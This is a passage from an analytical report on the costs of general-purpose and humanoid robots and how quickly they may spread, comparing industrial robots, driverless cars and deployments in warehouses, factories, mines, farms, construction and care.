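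Published estimates of robots' hourly cost vary widely, partly because they count different things. Minevich compares $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from JPMorgan and more than $35 from reports on early industrial use. The $2 covers energy, software, network and maintenance, but not the robot itself. JPMorgan's figure becomes $20 to $24 for each hour of human work if replacing one worker takes two robots. The investment bank William Blair forecasts operating costs below $10 an hour by the early 2030s, but that depends on the cost of a humanoid falling from about $100,000 to between $20,000 and $30,000.

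### Robots in homes

In a home, a robot's speed matters less than how much work it can take over. A Neo rented at $500 a month costs $6,000 a year. If it did chores that would take a person ten hours a week, it would cost about $11.50 for each hour of human work it replaced, even if the robot needed forty hours to do them. If it did only two hours' worth, the cost would be about $58 an hour. No household robot has yet been shown to do ten hours' worth of chores a week without help.

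Some companies sell cleaning instead of robots. Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for a humanoid that vacuums, wipes kitchen counters and takes out the trash (Broderick, 2026, *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots*). If the robot works at half a cleaner's pace, the customer pays $60 for the work a cleaner would do in an hour. A rival, Gatsby, charges a flat $150 per apartment, so the company bears the cost of a slow robot (Hart, 2026, *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*).

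These prices don't show that robots have become cheaper than cleaners. *Gianna Capezio Rents $30 Humanoid Robot for Cleaning Service* (Reed, 2026) reports that a $30-an-hour clean in San Francisco, which drew millions of views online, was teleoperated. The company was therefore paying for a person as well as a robot. It may accept the loss for the publicity and training data, but it could not replace many cleaners on those terms.

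A maker can profit from renting out robots if they are cheap enough to build. One Chinese company builds a household robot for a little over 20,000 yuan and rents it out for 3,000 yuan (about $446) a month, according to *Renting robots, by the month* (廖, 2026). The rent covers the building cost in about seven months if customers keep the robot that long and it needs few repairs.

### When possible automation isn't worth buying

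Economists have studied the gap between possible and profitable automation most closely in computer vision, which is used for tasks such as checking products for defects. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked workers how accurate a system would have to be to do their visual tasks, then estimated the cost of building and running one. They found that American businesses could profitably automate only 23 percent of this work, measured by the wages paid for it.

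In one example, a bakery employs five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that took over the checking would save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to develop and maintain. Even that saving would be hard to realize in full, because the checking adds up to less than a third of one baker's job, which isn't enough to eliminate a position.

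The 23 percent estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because companies can start with general AI models that already do some visual tasks well enough. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer economic model that also allows a system to take over part of a task. If each firm had to develop its own system, automation would be worthwhile for only 10.8 percent of the pay for visual tasks, mostly through partial automation. The figure would rise to 96.7 percent if firms in the same narrow industry shared systems, and to 99.6 percent if firms across the whole economy did.

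Firms would save less by sharing a robot policy than they do by sharing software, because they can split the cost of training but each still needs its own robots. In the worked example, the machine and its upkeep cost $11.60 per human-equivalent hour no matter how many firms use the same policy. Sharing helps most if it makes robots general enough to start work without costly integration at each site.

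Li and colleagues also found that firms often save most by automating only part of a task, because the last few percentage points of accuracy are expensive. For physical work, this may mean keeping someone on site to handle the exceptions. A shop with one robot can't keep that person busy the way a warehouse with 50 robots can. Small firms are also more likely to run a single shift, and a Digit rented for one shift costs $51 an hour.

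Each time a robot's task changes, it needs new integration work, which raises the cost again. If the $30,000 robot in the example needed $25,000 of integration work every year instead of once in three years, that alone would add $20 per human-equivalent hour. This expense matters to a firm that does short contract jobs, though a factory that makes the same part for a decade can ignore it. A truly general-purpose robot would avoid most of the expense, which is a better reason to pay extra for one than its human shape.

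A robot has to work much faster to break even where wages are low. If a worker and a supervisor each cost $25 an hour, the example robot breaks even at about 22 percent of human speed. If each costs $5 an hour, it has to reach 68 percent, because the robot itself costs the same. Robots may therefore replace warehouse workers in rich countries years before they do in poorer ones. The gap could narrow, however. IDTechEx, a research firm, expects labor costs to rise faster in China than in the United States.

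A general-purpose robot also has to compete with simpler machines. Rivière and Denain expect purpose-built automation to outperform a robot trained for a single task, and the box-unloading robot Stretch already seems to work faster than a person. Homes already have dishwashers and washing machines, and makers ship tens of millions of robot vacuums. By comparison, Hart reports that only about 7,000 humanoids were in industrial and professional service use in 2025. The simpler machines take some of the easiest work, so a humanoid has fewer hours of use over which to spread its cost.

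## How quickly earlier machines spread

Machines can take decades to spread even after they become cheaper than the workers they replace. The speed at which earlier machines spread is therefore the default estimate for general-purpose robots, unless there is good reason to think they will be different. The closest precedent is the industrial robot, which companies have been buying for 65 years.

### Industrial robots since 1961

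General Motors installed the first industrial robot, a Unimate, in New Jersey in 1961 to lift hot metal out of a die-casting machine, according to Assembly's *Global Automotive Industry Employs One Million Robots*. Its maker, Unimation, licensed the technology to Kawasaki in Japan. Other American companies entered the field in the 1970s, but few survived, according to the Computer History Museum's *Putting Robots to Work*. By 1995 the world had about 650,000 robots, nearly 60 percent of them in Japan, as *News from the International Federation of Robotics* (1996) reports.

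The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, now puts the number of robots operating in factories worldwide at 5 million (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). The table also uses figures from *IFR* (Wiley Industry News, 2020) and *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2025).

| Year | Industrial robots in use | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
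|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 650,000 | |
| 2014 | About 1.5 million | 4% |
| 2019 | 2.7 million | 13% |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 11% |
| 2025 | 5 million | 9% |

From 2014 to 2025 the world's stock of industrial robots grew by about 12 percent a year. At that rate it doubles about every six years (ln 2/ln 1.12) and would grow tenfold in about 20 years, to 50 million robots in about 2045.

The International Federation of Robotics estimates the totals by assuming that every robot works for 12 years and then leaves service, except where a country has its own figures, according to its *WR Industrial Robots 2017 Chapter 1* (2017). Growth has been uneven. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, sales in the Far East fell to less than half their earlier record, according to *World survey reports boom in robot investment*. Worldwide installations hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, then rose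 11 percent to just over 600,000 in 2025. The federation expects them to grow about 8 percent a year, reaching 806,000 in 2029.

China accounts for much of the recent growth. Its robot stock grew by 21 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, fast enough to double in less than four years. The federation's president credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The next table shows the five largest markets, with densities from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*.

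| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 193 |
| United States | About 38,500 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | 469 |
| World | Over 600,000 | 152 |

Even South Korea, the most automated country by this measure, has more than nine factory workers for every robot. Robot density depends heavily on how many workers are counted. The International Federation of Robotics' *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) reported 567 robots per 10,000 workers in China in 2024, which would have ranked it third in the world. Newer Chinese employment data cut that figure to 166, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*. The world average of 152 is also lower than the 177 first published for 2024. The number of robots rose, so the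 same correction probably explains the drop.

### Why cars and electronics still dominate

Electronics makers bought 24 percent of the industrial robots installed in 2024, carmakers 23 percent, metal and machinery companies 16 percent, and food and drink companies 4 percent. In the United States, carmakers installed about 13,500 of 38,000 robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

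The main reason is the cost of engineering each task. Designing the gripper, parts feeder, safety fence and program for one job might cost $100,000. That would add 10 cents to the cost of each part in a run of a million identical car parts, but $50 to the cost of each cabinet in a workshop that makes 2,000 before changing the design.

Small firms also struggle to find people to do this engineering. Müller writes that robots require a wide range of skills, such as machine vision and process design, and that the specialist companies that supply them are often the bottleneck. Even so, robots are gradually spreading beyond car factories. Installations in metal and machinery grew by 12 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, compared with 5 percent in the car industry.

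Growth has been faster outside factories. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 percent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). The largest group, 117,000 robots, was for transport and logistics, where much of the work is navigation.

### Tractors, electric motors and televisions

The table gives approximate American dates for two machines that changed physical work, electric motors and tractors, and for televisions, which spread unusually fast. The percentages are shares of factory power for electric motors, farms for tractors, and households for televisions.

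| Technology | Early product | 10% | 50% | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | 1884 | 1903 | 1919 | 16 |
| Gasoline tractors | 1892 | 1928 | 1951 | 23 |
| Televisions | 1939 | 1950 | 1954 | 4 |

Factories had to change far more to benefit from electricity than households did to use a television. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), explains why. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Giving each machine its own motor saved more, because engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. Few owners wanted to scrap a plant that still worked, so growing industries that were building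 new factories switched first.

Putting a humanoid robot at a worker's old bench is like replacing a factory's steam engine with a large electric motor. It may save a wage, but a workplace designed around robots could save much more and would take longer to build.

Tractors spread slowly for different reasons. Early ones were heavy and couldn't work between rows of growing crops. In 1924, International Harvester introduced the Farmall, a general-purpose tractor that could, but more than 25 years passed before half of American farms had a tractor. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri (2014) argue that many farmers kept their horses because it made sense to, not because they were stubborn or slow to learn. Tractors kept improving for decades, and farm wages were low until the 1940s.

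If Manuelli and Seshadri are right, much of the delay in the historical base rate was time spent waiting for a better machine or higher wages. A robot that was already good and cheap when it went on sale would avoid some of that delay. Other delays would probably remain, because David found that electric motors were useful long before most factories could take full advantage of them.

### Whether adoption has become faster

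*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

The 45-year figure includes poor countries that received inventions late, so it overstates the likely delay in a rich one. But it counts a technology as adopted once it arrives, and a country can have a few robots long before they do much of its work. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) separates the two stages and finds that the gap between rich and poor countries in arrival times had narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies had widened. Shorter lags are therefore good evidence that robots will reach most countries quickly, but much weaker evidence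 that they will soon do most of the physical work there.

Studies like these may also make adoption look too fast, because they follow technologies that eventually succeeded. Unsuccessful machines never reached half of their potential users, so there is no time to that point to measure.

### Driverless cars

The driverless car is a good modern example of the gap between a demonstration and widespread use. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98 percent of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organized by DARPA. In 2009 Google began the driverless car project that is now Waymo.

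In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

Much of the extra time went to handling rare situations. As Cotra and Lee discuss, Waymo's software could handle about 99 percent of cases a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. That required cutting failures by a factor of 100. Household robots that fail in nearly half their trials have further to go, although most of their mistakes are less dangerous than a car's.

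Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. This is Waymo's own analysis, but it covers enough driving to be strong evidence that the technology works.

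Widespread use of driverless cars is still far off. Uber alone handled about 11 billion trips in 2024, or more than 200 million a week. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

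The freeway pause shows how one kind of mistake can affect a whole fleet. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same error, so a regulator has reason to stop them all, whereas a human who drives badly loses only their own licence. The same would apply to a million robots with the same policy. However, a software update can also fix a shared fault in every machine much faster than anyone could retrain a million drivers.

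Driverless cars may be a pessimistic comparison for some robots. The cars share public roads with people who never agreed to the risk, and a mistake at speed can kill. A robot folding towels behind a fence needs far less proof of safety. The comparison is much closer for robots that lift patients or carry boiling water near children.

### Starship's delivery robots

Starship's delivery robots carry much less risk. They are wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at about four miles an hour. Timothy B. Lee saw them at George Mason University six years before his conversation with Ajeya Cotra. They worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but most people still never see one of its robots. In October 2025 it reported a fleet of about 2,700.

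Lee can't say exactly why growth wasn't faster. He doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough, and suspects that growth was held back by work on reliability and repairs, the labor needed to look after the robots, and thin profit margins. Cheap deliveries leave little money to pay for this work. Household chores and other low-paid work could present the same problem, since a robot can do the job and still earn too little to attract rapid investment. Starship's experience is less relevant to jobs in which employers pay a lot or can't find enough workers.

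### How far the base rate applies

The largest obstacle for industrial robots was the cost of engineering each task. General-purpose robots would avoid most of that cost, and a shortage of specialist companies would matter less. AI is already reducing the cost somewhat. The International Federation of Robotics says that easier programming and integration are opening automation to new customers. If the trend continues, 12 percent growth is probably too low an estimate for truly general robots.

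Even a robot that learns easily would face other obstacles. Someone has to decide who pays when it injures a visitor, whether it may work alone at night, and which employee is responsible for it. Robots that can use existing doors and tools would avoid some of the rebuilding that delayed factories' switch to electric power, but many old buildings have narrow stairs and no room for a charger.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) make a general version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. *AI as Normal Technology* cites the 40 years that electricity took to replace steam in factories as a precedent. The argument is strongest for hospitals, building sites and other workplaces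 with many rules and many parties to satisfy. It is weaker where a new company can open a warehouse designed for robots and take customers from slower rivals, although building the warehouse still takes time.

Early growth rates can also mislead forecasters. The number of industrial robots grew from one Unimate in 1961 to 650,000 in 1995, an average of 48 percent a year, but growth averaged 4 percent over the next 19 years. Humanoid shipments are now growing even faster than early industrial robots did, as expected for a new product with few units in use. Cotra asks whether extrapolating would be right if capable robots were in production and output doubled every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it has started, but he doubts that robots that break down every week would keep finding buyers.

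Projections of how quickly robots will spread depend heavily on the precedent chosen. Suppose the world has 80,000 working general-purpose robots at the end of 2026, a generous figure because it counts every humanoid ever shipped. If that number grew by 12 percent a year, as the stock of industrial robots has recently, it would take 63 years to reach 100 million. At 48 percent, the average for the industrial robot's first decades, it would take 18 years. The faster rate is the fairer comparison for a new machine, but sustaining it would require adding more than 30 million robots in the final year. Industrial robots stopped growing that fast well before their stock reached a million.

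## Prospects in warehouses, factories, farms, building sites, mines and care

Robots have advanced much further in some sectors than in others, and one likely reason is that owners can control some workplaces more than others. A carmaker can have every part delivered to the same spot at the same angle. A warehouse operator controls the building but not the shapes of the goods that arrive. A mine operator controls who drives on the mine's roads, but digging changes the pit. Crops and animals vary, building sites change daily, and care workers handle people who may be frightened or in pain. If control determined how fast automation advanced, the sectors would have progressed in roughly this order.

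### Factories

Scripted robots took over the most predictable factory jobs decades ago. In a modern car plant they do nearly all the welding and painting of the body, while people do most of the final assembly, such as routing cables and fitting trim. Tesla tried to automate more of this work for its Model 3 and gave up on parts of it in 2018. One robot, meant to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs, kept failing to pick up the mats, which Tesla later found the car didn't need.

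Carmakers are now trying humanoid robots, mostly on the simpler job of moving parts to the next worker or machine. The best-documented trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots from Figure took sheet metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where an ordinary industrial robot welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running time.

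Figure's robots averaged about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. The target was 84 seconds for a set of three parts, so they worked at a little over half the target pace, though the running time may include waits for the production line. Figure also aimed to place more than 99 percent of parts correctly and to need no human intervention during a shift, but the published totals don't show how often a person had to step in.

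BMW has since started testing a newer Figure robot that moves components from containers into trolleys. In Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), a BMW logistics executive says the humanoids are still slower than people but improving quickly. BMW is also testing a wheeled humanoid in battery assembly and component manufacturing in Leipzig. Mercedes is testing humanoids from the American company Apptronik for sorting and handling components.

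Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that its Atlas humanoids would start arranging parts for human assemblers at its Georgia factory in 2028 and begin assembling components by 2030. These are company targets, but they indicate how long a carmaker that owns its robot supplier expects to need. The farm equipment maker AGCO plans to use Agility's Digit at a Kansas factory in 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

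CATL's humanoids plug cables into battery packs, a job that is harder than most of these and exposes human workers to high voltage. But the reliability CATL reports is for a single operation in a setting it designed.

Some experts doubt that humanoids will add much. Ben Armstrong, head of MIT's Industrial Performance Center, said they can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", Carscoops reports. He meant that simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. A factory that wants parts moved from a container to a trolley might only need a different container. GM is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, and its product chief doubts that legs are useful in a factory.

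Rivière and Denain describe a broader version of this doubt. On one view, manufacturers have already divided their work between specialized machines and people who mainly think, so more dexterous robots would help but change little. On the other, general robots would let small factories automate jobs that could never justify a custom production line. Final assembly is good evidence against the first view, because car companies have had strong reasons to automate it and still employ many people to do it. But the humanoid trials have mostly not included final assembly, so they provide little evidence that robots will soon be able to do it.

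### Warehouses

Amazon deployed its millionth robot in June 2025, according to Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025). Most of these robots carry shelves or carts around a building, and people do most of the handling when the goods arrive. Amazon expected a new AI model for directing the robots to improve the fleet's travel times by 10 percent, which would move goods faster but not automate their handling.

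Amazon is also automating some of the handling. Its Vulcan system picks goods from fabric shelves and stows new ones there. Amazon's workers stow items more than 14 billion times a year. Each shelf compartment is crowded with different products, held in by elastic bands across the front. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot does what a person would do with two hands. One machine pulls the bands aside. A second pushes the existing items over with a thin metal plank, then feeds in the new item using small conveyor belts built into its gripper.

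The results are among the most detailed any company has published for robot manipulation at work. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. People were faster inside the compartment, but the robots saved time by opening the bands while collecting the next item.

| Result of 100,000 attempts | Share |
|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% |
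| Item not stowed, but still in the gripper for another try | 9.3% |
| Item fell to the floor | 3.8% |
| Item damaged | 0.2% |
| Other problem, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |

The success rate is well below the 99 percent that roboticists gave Rivière and Denain for warehouse robots. Stowing an item in a crowded compartment is harder than picking up a box. The system is also designed to take some risks, because a failed attempt that leaves the item in the gripper loses only about 19 seconds on average. Dropped and damaged items are more serious, since a person has to deal with them.

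These figures give a rough estimate of the labor the system saves. One person checks incoming items and feeds three robots, which together stow 672 items an hour, 2.8 times as many as one person stowing by hand. At the measured rates, the three robots would also cause about 38 drops, damaged items and other problems an hour. If each took a person one minute to fix, output per person would fall to about 1.7 times that of stowing by hand. Hudson and colleagues conclude that expanding the system further will require a disproportionate effort to reduce defects.

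The supply of robots would not be much of an obstacle. Amazon designed the stowing system to handle 80 percent of items and run for more than 20 hours a day. If each robot stowed 224 items an hour, about 7,000 could handle that share of Amazon's stowing. Manufacturers shipped more than twice that many humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, though a stowing station is larger and more complicated than a humanoid.

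Amazon also drops robots that don't work out. In October 2025 it presented Blue Jay, which coordinated several robotic arms at one station. According to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon had stopped using it by late February 2026 but planned to reuse the technology. Even an announcement by the most experienced buyer of warehouse robots is therefore weak evidence of lasting use.

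In June 2026 Amazon introduced a mobile robot that takes instructions in ordinary conversation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). HumanoidMegaHub reported in December that Amazon had built a robot model with 62 billion parameters, several times as many as most leading robot models, and that it was already running on 500 robots. The model's size does not prove that it is reliable, and 500 robots are only 0.05 percent of Amazon's fleet of a million. But Amazon can test the model on real orders and could extend it to many more robots if it performs well.

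Other companies have concentrated on moving boxes. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads containers for companies including the clothing company Gap. The logistics company DHL said that Stretch could unload up to 700 boxes an hour, and in May 2025 it agreed to take 1,000 more of the robots. Boxes suit robots because they have flat sides that suction cups can hold. People are also glad to give up lifting them in a hot trailer.

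GXO, which uses Digit in its Georgia warehouse, plans to test Apptronik's Apollo humanoid on a wider range of jobs (picking, packing, sorting and moving containers) from 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If the robots meet targets for productivity and safety, GXO intends to use up to 1,000 over four years. GXO has about 150,000 employees, so 1,000 robots would be less than one for every hundred employees.

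Robots can raise output without removing many jobs. In October 2026 the Japanese retailer Aeon opened a logistics centre with more than 90 robots, which HumanoidMegaHub describes as three to four times as productive as people. The centre needed 39 fewer workers. If each robot had replaced three people, it would have needed around 270 fewer, so the productivity figure probably applies only to certain tasks, or the centre handles more goods. Automation also creates some physical work. At Amazon's highly automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, robots required 30 percent more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*.

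### Mines

Driverless trucks have worked in mines for much longer than driverless taxis have in cities. The mining company Rio Tinto began testing them in 2008 in the Pilbara, a remote iron ore region of Western Australia. The trucks carry ore and waste rock from the digging machine to a crusher or dump. They follow mapped roads by satellite positioning and detect obstacles with radar and lasers.

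The research company GlobalData counted 1,068 driverless haul trucks at surface mines worldwide in May 2022. The number has grown considerably since then, especially in China, where the energy company Huaneng began using 100 electric ones at one coal mine in May 2025.

Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, or about a month of continuous work, and that loading and hauling cost about 15 percent less per unit. The trucks gained the extra time by working through breaks and shift changes. These are the company's own figures, but Rio Tinto and its competitors kept buying the trucks for years, which suggests that the savings were real.

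Mines suit driverless vehicles unusually well. The company owns the roads, can keep pedestrians off them, and can fit every other vehicle with a transmitter that sends its position to the trucks. Each truck costs millions of dollars and, without automation, would need four or five drivers to keep it running day and night, often flown in and housed at the company's expense. The company can therefore afford expensive sensors and a control room, which would be much harder to justify for a robot that replaces one low-paid worker.

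Most of the remaining mining jobs involve physical manipulation. People repair the trucks, change tyres taller than themselves, place explosives, clear spills and usually operate the machines that load the ore. Some work has moved off site. Rio Tinto's controllers, for example, supervise its Pilbara mines from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Drilling machines can also work without an operator on board. But nobody has shown a robot that can do the general repair work of a mine mechanic, who deals with rusted bolts, heavy parts and faults that differ every time.

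### Farms

Dairy farmers have used milking robots since 1992, when the first ones were installed in the Netherlands. A cow walks into a stall when she wants the feed inside. The robot identifies her by a tag, cleans her teats, finds them with a laser or camera and attaches the milking cups. It also checks the milk for signs of infection. One stall can serve about 60 cows.

Milking robots manipulate a live animal, and they were in commercial use long before robots could fold a towel. They work partly because farmers changed the rest of the job. The stall holds the cow in roughly the same position each time, feed attracts her to it, and farmers often sell cows whose udders don't suit the machine. In a survey of more than 200 Canadian farms, Tse and colleagues (2018) found that the time farmers spent on milking fell by 62 percent after they switched, from 5.2 hours a day to 2.0. People still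 had to fetch reluctant cows, clean the equipment and answer alarms at night.

Satellite steering already guides tractors across more than half of the American land planted with major crops such as corn and soybeans, usually with a farmer in the cab. In 2022 John Deere introduced a tractor that could till a field with nobody on board, using cameras to detect obstacles while the farmer monitored it by phone. The company wants to offer driverless equipment for every stage of growing corn and soybeans by 2030.

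Driverless tractors will probably save less labor than they seem to. One person with a large tractor can already cover hundreds of acres, and much of the remaining work is awkward tasks around the machine, such as refilling seed, clearing blocked tools and moving between fields on public roads. The main benefit may be timing, because a tractor that works all night can finish planting before it rains.

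Fruit picking employs far more people and has resisted automation for decades. Bac and colleagues (2014) reviewed 50 projects on robots for harvesting fruit and vegetables. On average the robots harvested 66 percent of the crop, took 33 seconds per piece and damaged 5 percent of the fruit. They also damaged the stalk in 45 percent of cases, which matters for crops that buyers expect to have a neat stalk. None of the robots had reached the market, and Bac and colleagues found no clear improvement over thirty years.

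A later test shows how much the plants affect the result. Arad and colleagues (2020) tried a pepper-picking robot called SWEEPER in a commercial greenhouse. It took an average of 24 seconds per pepper and harvested 18 percent of the fruit under normal growing conditions. When the researchers removed leaves and neighbouring fruit in the way, it harvested 61 percent. A human picker needs only a few seconds per pepper and can reach behind the leaves.

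These tests predate recent policies trained on large collections of robot data, so they may underestimate what a new machine could do. Several companies have begun offering robots for greenhouse tomatoes and strawberries. But better policies solve only part of the problem, because ripe fruit bruises easily and a harvest lasts only a few weeks. A robot that stands idle for the rest of the year has to recover its cost quickly. Growers can help by training trees into flat walls of fruit, but an orchard takes years to replant.

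### Building sites

Construction companies have a strong reason to automate. Rivière and Denain put the American shortage of skilled construction workers in the hundreds of thousands, and the industry's productivity has barely grown in decades. Most robots on building sites do one task, such as demolition, surveying or bricklaying.

Automation in construction has advanced furthest in steps that involve little contact. Small wheeled machines print the positions of walls and pipes on a concrete floor directly from the building's digital plan. This is mainly navigation, and a mistake wastes some paint. Excavators can dig trenches or drive posts for solar farms without an operator in the cab, on large open sites where errors of a few centimetres seldom matter and the company can keep people away.

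Bricklaying machines are fast under the right conditions. The makers of SAM100, an American bricklaying robot, said it could lay about 3,000 bricks a day, compared with around 500 for a mason. But masons still worked beside it, smoothing the mortar and building the corners, and workers had to set up and move its track. The robot was therefore most useful on long, plain walls. Hadrian X, an Australian machine, uses a truck-mounted boom to lay large blocks with glue instead of mortar. This changes the building method to suit the robot, so it can't simply take over an existing bricklayer's job.

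Japanese construction companies tried to solve these problems in the 1980s and 1990s by developing well over a hundred kinds of robot, for jobs such as finishing concrete and fitting ceiling panels. Few stayed in use, because moving and setting up a machine often took more effort than it saved. Two of the companies, Shimizu and Obayashi, also built covered factories with automated cranes, which sat on top of an unfinished tower and rose with it. These sheltered the work from the weather and gave builders more control over the position of parts, but they were too expensive to become standard.

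Making parts of a building in an ordinary factory is a cheaper way to get the same control over a robot's surroundings. Robots could then do much of the carpentry and wiring for new houses. Repairs and renovations have to be done on site, though, and a robot in an old house may have to work around a family, a sloping floor and pipes that aren't on any plan. General-purpose robots would help most with this kind of work, but it also requires the most transfer of skills to unfamiliar settings.

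### Care

Robots in care homes mostly monitor and entertain people. Bed sensors can alert staff when a resident stops breathing normally or is about to get up, which saves some night rounds. Care workers operate lifting machines that help move people between a bed and a chair. Companion robots include Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to touch and sound.

Japan has the longest experience with care robots, because its population is old and it has trouble recruiting care workers. Its government has subsidized the robots since the 2010s, but in a 2019 national survey of more than 9,000 care institutions, only about 10 percent had introduced one.

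*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) compared Japanese nursing homes, using regional differences in subsidies to help separate the effect of robots from other differences between the homes. Homes with robots employed more care workers, mainly on part-time or temporary contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. The robots seem to have made the work easier without replacing workers. However, most were monitoring systems, so the study provides little evidence about how robots that could wash and dress people would affect employment.

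*Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), by the anthropologist James Wright, gives a less favourable picture, based on detailed observation of the introduction of three robots in one care home. Staff stopped using Hug, a lifting machine, after a few days, because wheeling it from room to room took time away from residents. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it to get residents to join in. One home can't represent a whole country, but this case shows that a robot can do its task and still add to the staff's work.

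Companion robots have modest benefits. In an Australian trial with 415 people who had dementia, Moyle and colleagues (2017) compared Paro, a robotic toy seal, with usual care and with the same seal switched off. The working robot held people's attention better than the switched-off one but did little more to calm agitation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from holding something soft.

Japan's staffing rules are another measure of how much labor these machines save. Since 2024, some care facilities that use technology and meet other conditions may employ 0.9 care workers for every three residents instead of one. Regulators evidently accepted a reduction in care staff of about 10 percent, which is far from automating the job.

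Physical care is harder for robots than almost any other work because they must move heavy bodies without injuring fragile skin. A care worker who turns someone in bed feels resistance, notices a wince and changes grip. Researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo have shown a 150-kilogram humanoid called AIREC rolling a person onto his side, as carers do when changing nappies or preventing bedsores. Turning a healthy volunteer who lies still is much easier than turning a confused resident who grabs the robot's arm. In 2025 the project's leader hoped that AIREC would be ready for care homes around 2030, at a price of at least 10 million yen (about $67,000).

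Care robots also have to be very reliable. If a home has 50 residents and a robot moves each of them ten times a day, a 1 percent failure rate means five failed lifts a day, and a failed lift can break a hip. The home, the robot's maker and the company that supplied its control software might then dispute who should pay. Insurers may insist that a person stay in the room until there is a long safety record, which would remove most of the saving. Some residents will also refuse to let a machine wash them, and people with advanced dementia may be unable to understand or consent to what it is doing. Others may prefer a machine, especially for help with using the toilet.

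### Whether control predicts progress

More controlled workplaces tend to automate first, but this pattern is clear only at the extremes. Factories have the most robots, and physical care has almost none that work without a person. There are large exceptions in between. Mines replaced truck drivers years before car plants could automate cable fitting, and milking robots succeeded on ordinary farms while fruit-picking robots failed in tidy greenhouses.

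Part of the reason is that driving tolerates larger errors than manipulation does. The value of each machine's output also matters. Running an expensive truck for an extra month a year pays for a lot of engineering, whereas each pepper a robot picks sells for very little.

Comparing whole sectors also hides changes within them. Scripted machines took over the predictable factory jobs long ago, so the remaining work is harder than the average factory job used to be. As a result, autonomous manipulation has gone further in warehouses, where goods vary too much for a script but most tasks involve only picking things up and putting them down. An owner's freedom to change the job may predict automation better than how orderly the workplace was beforehand. Dairy farmers had this freedom because they could rebuild stalls and choose different cows to suit the robots, but care homes can't choose their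 residents on that basis.

| Sector | Most advanced use | Main obstacle to the rest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Scripted welding and painting; humanoids in trials moving parts | Flexible parts, tight fits and cheaper simple machines | Strong for scripted robots; company totals for humanoids |
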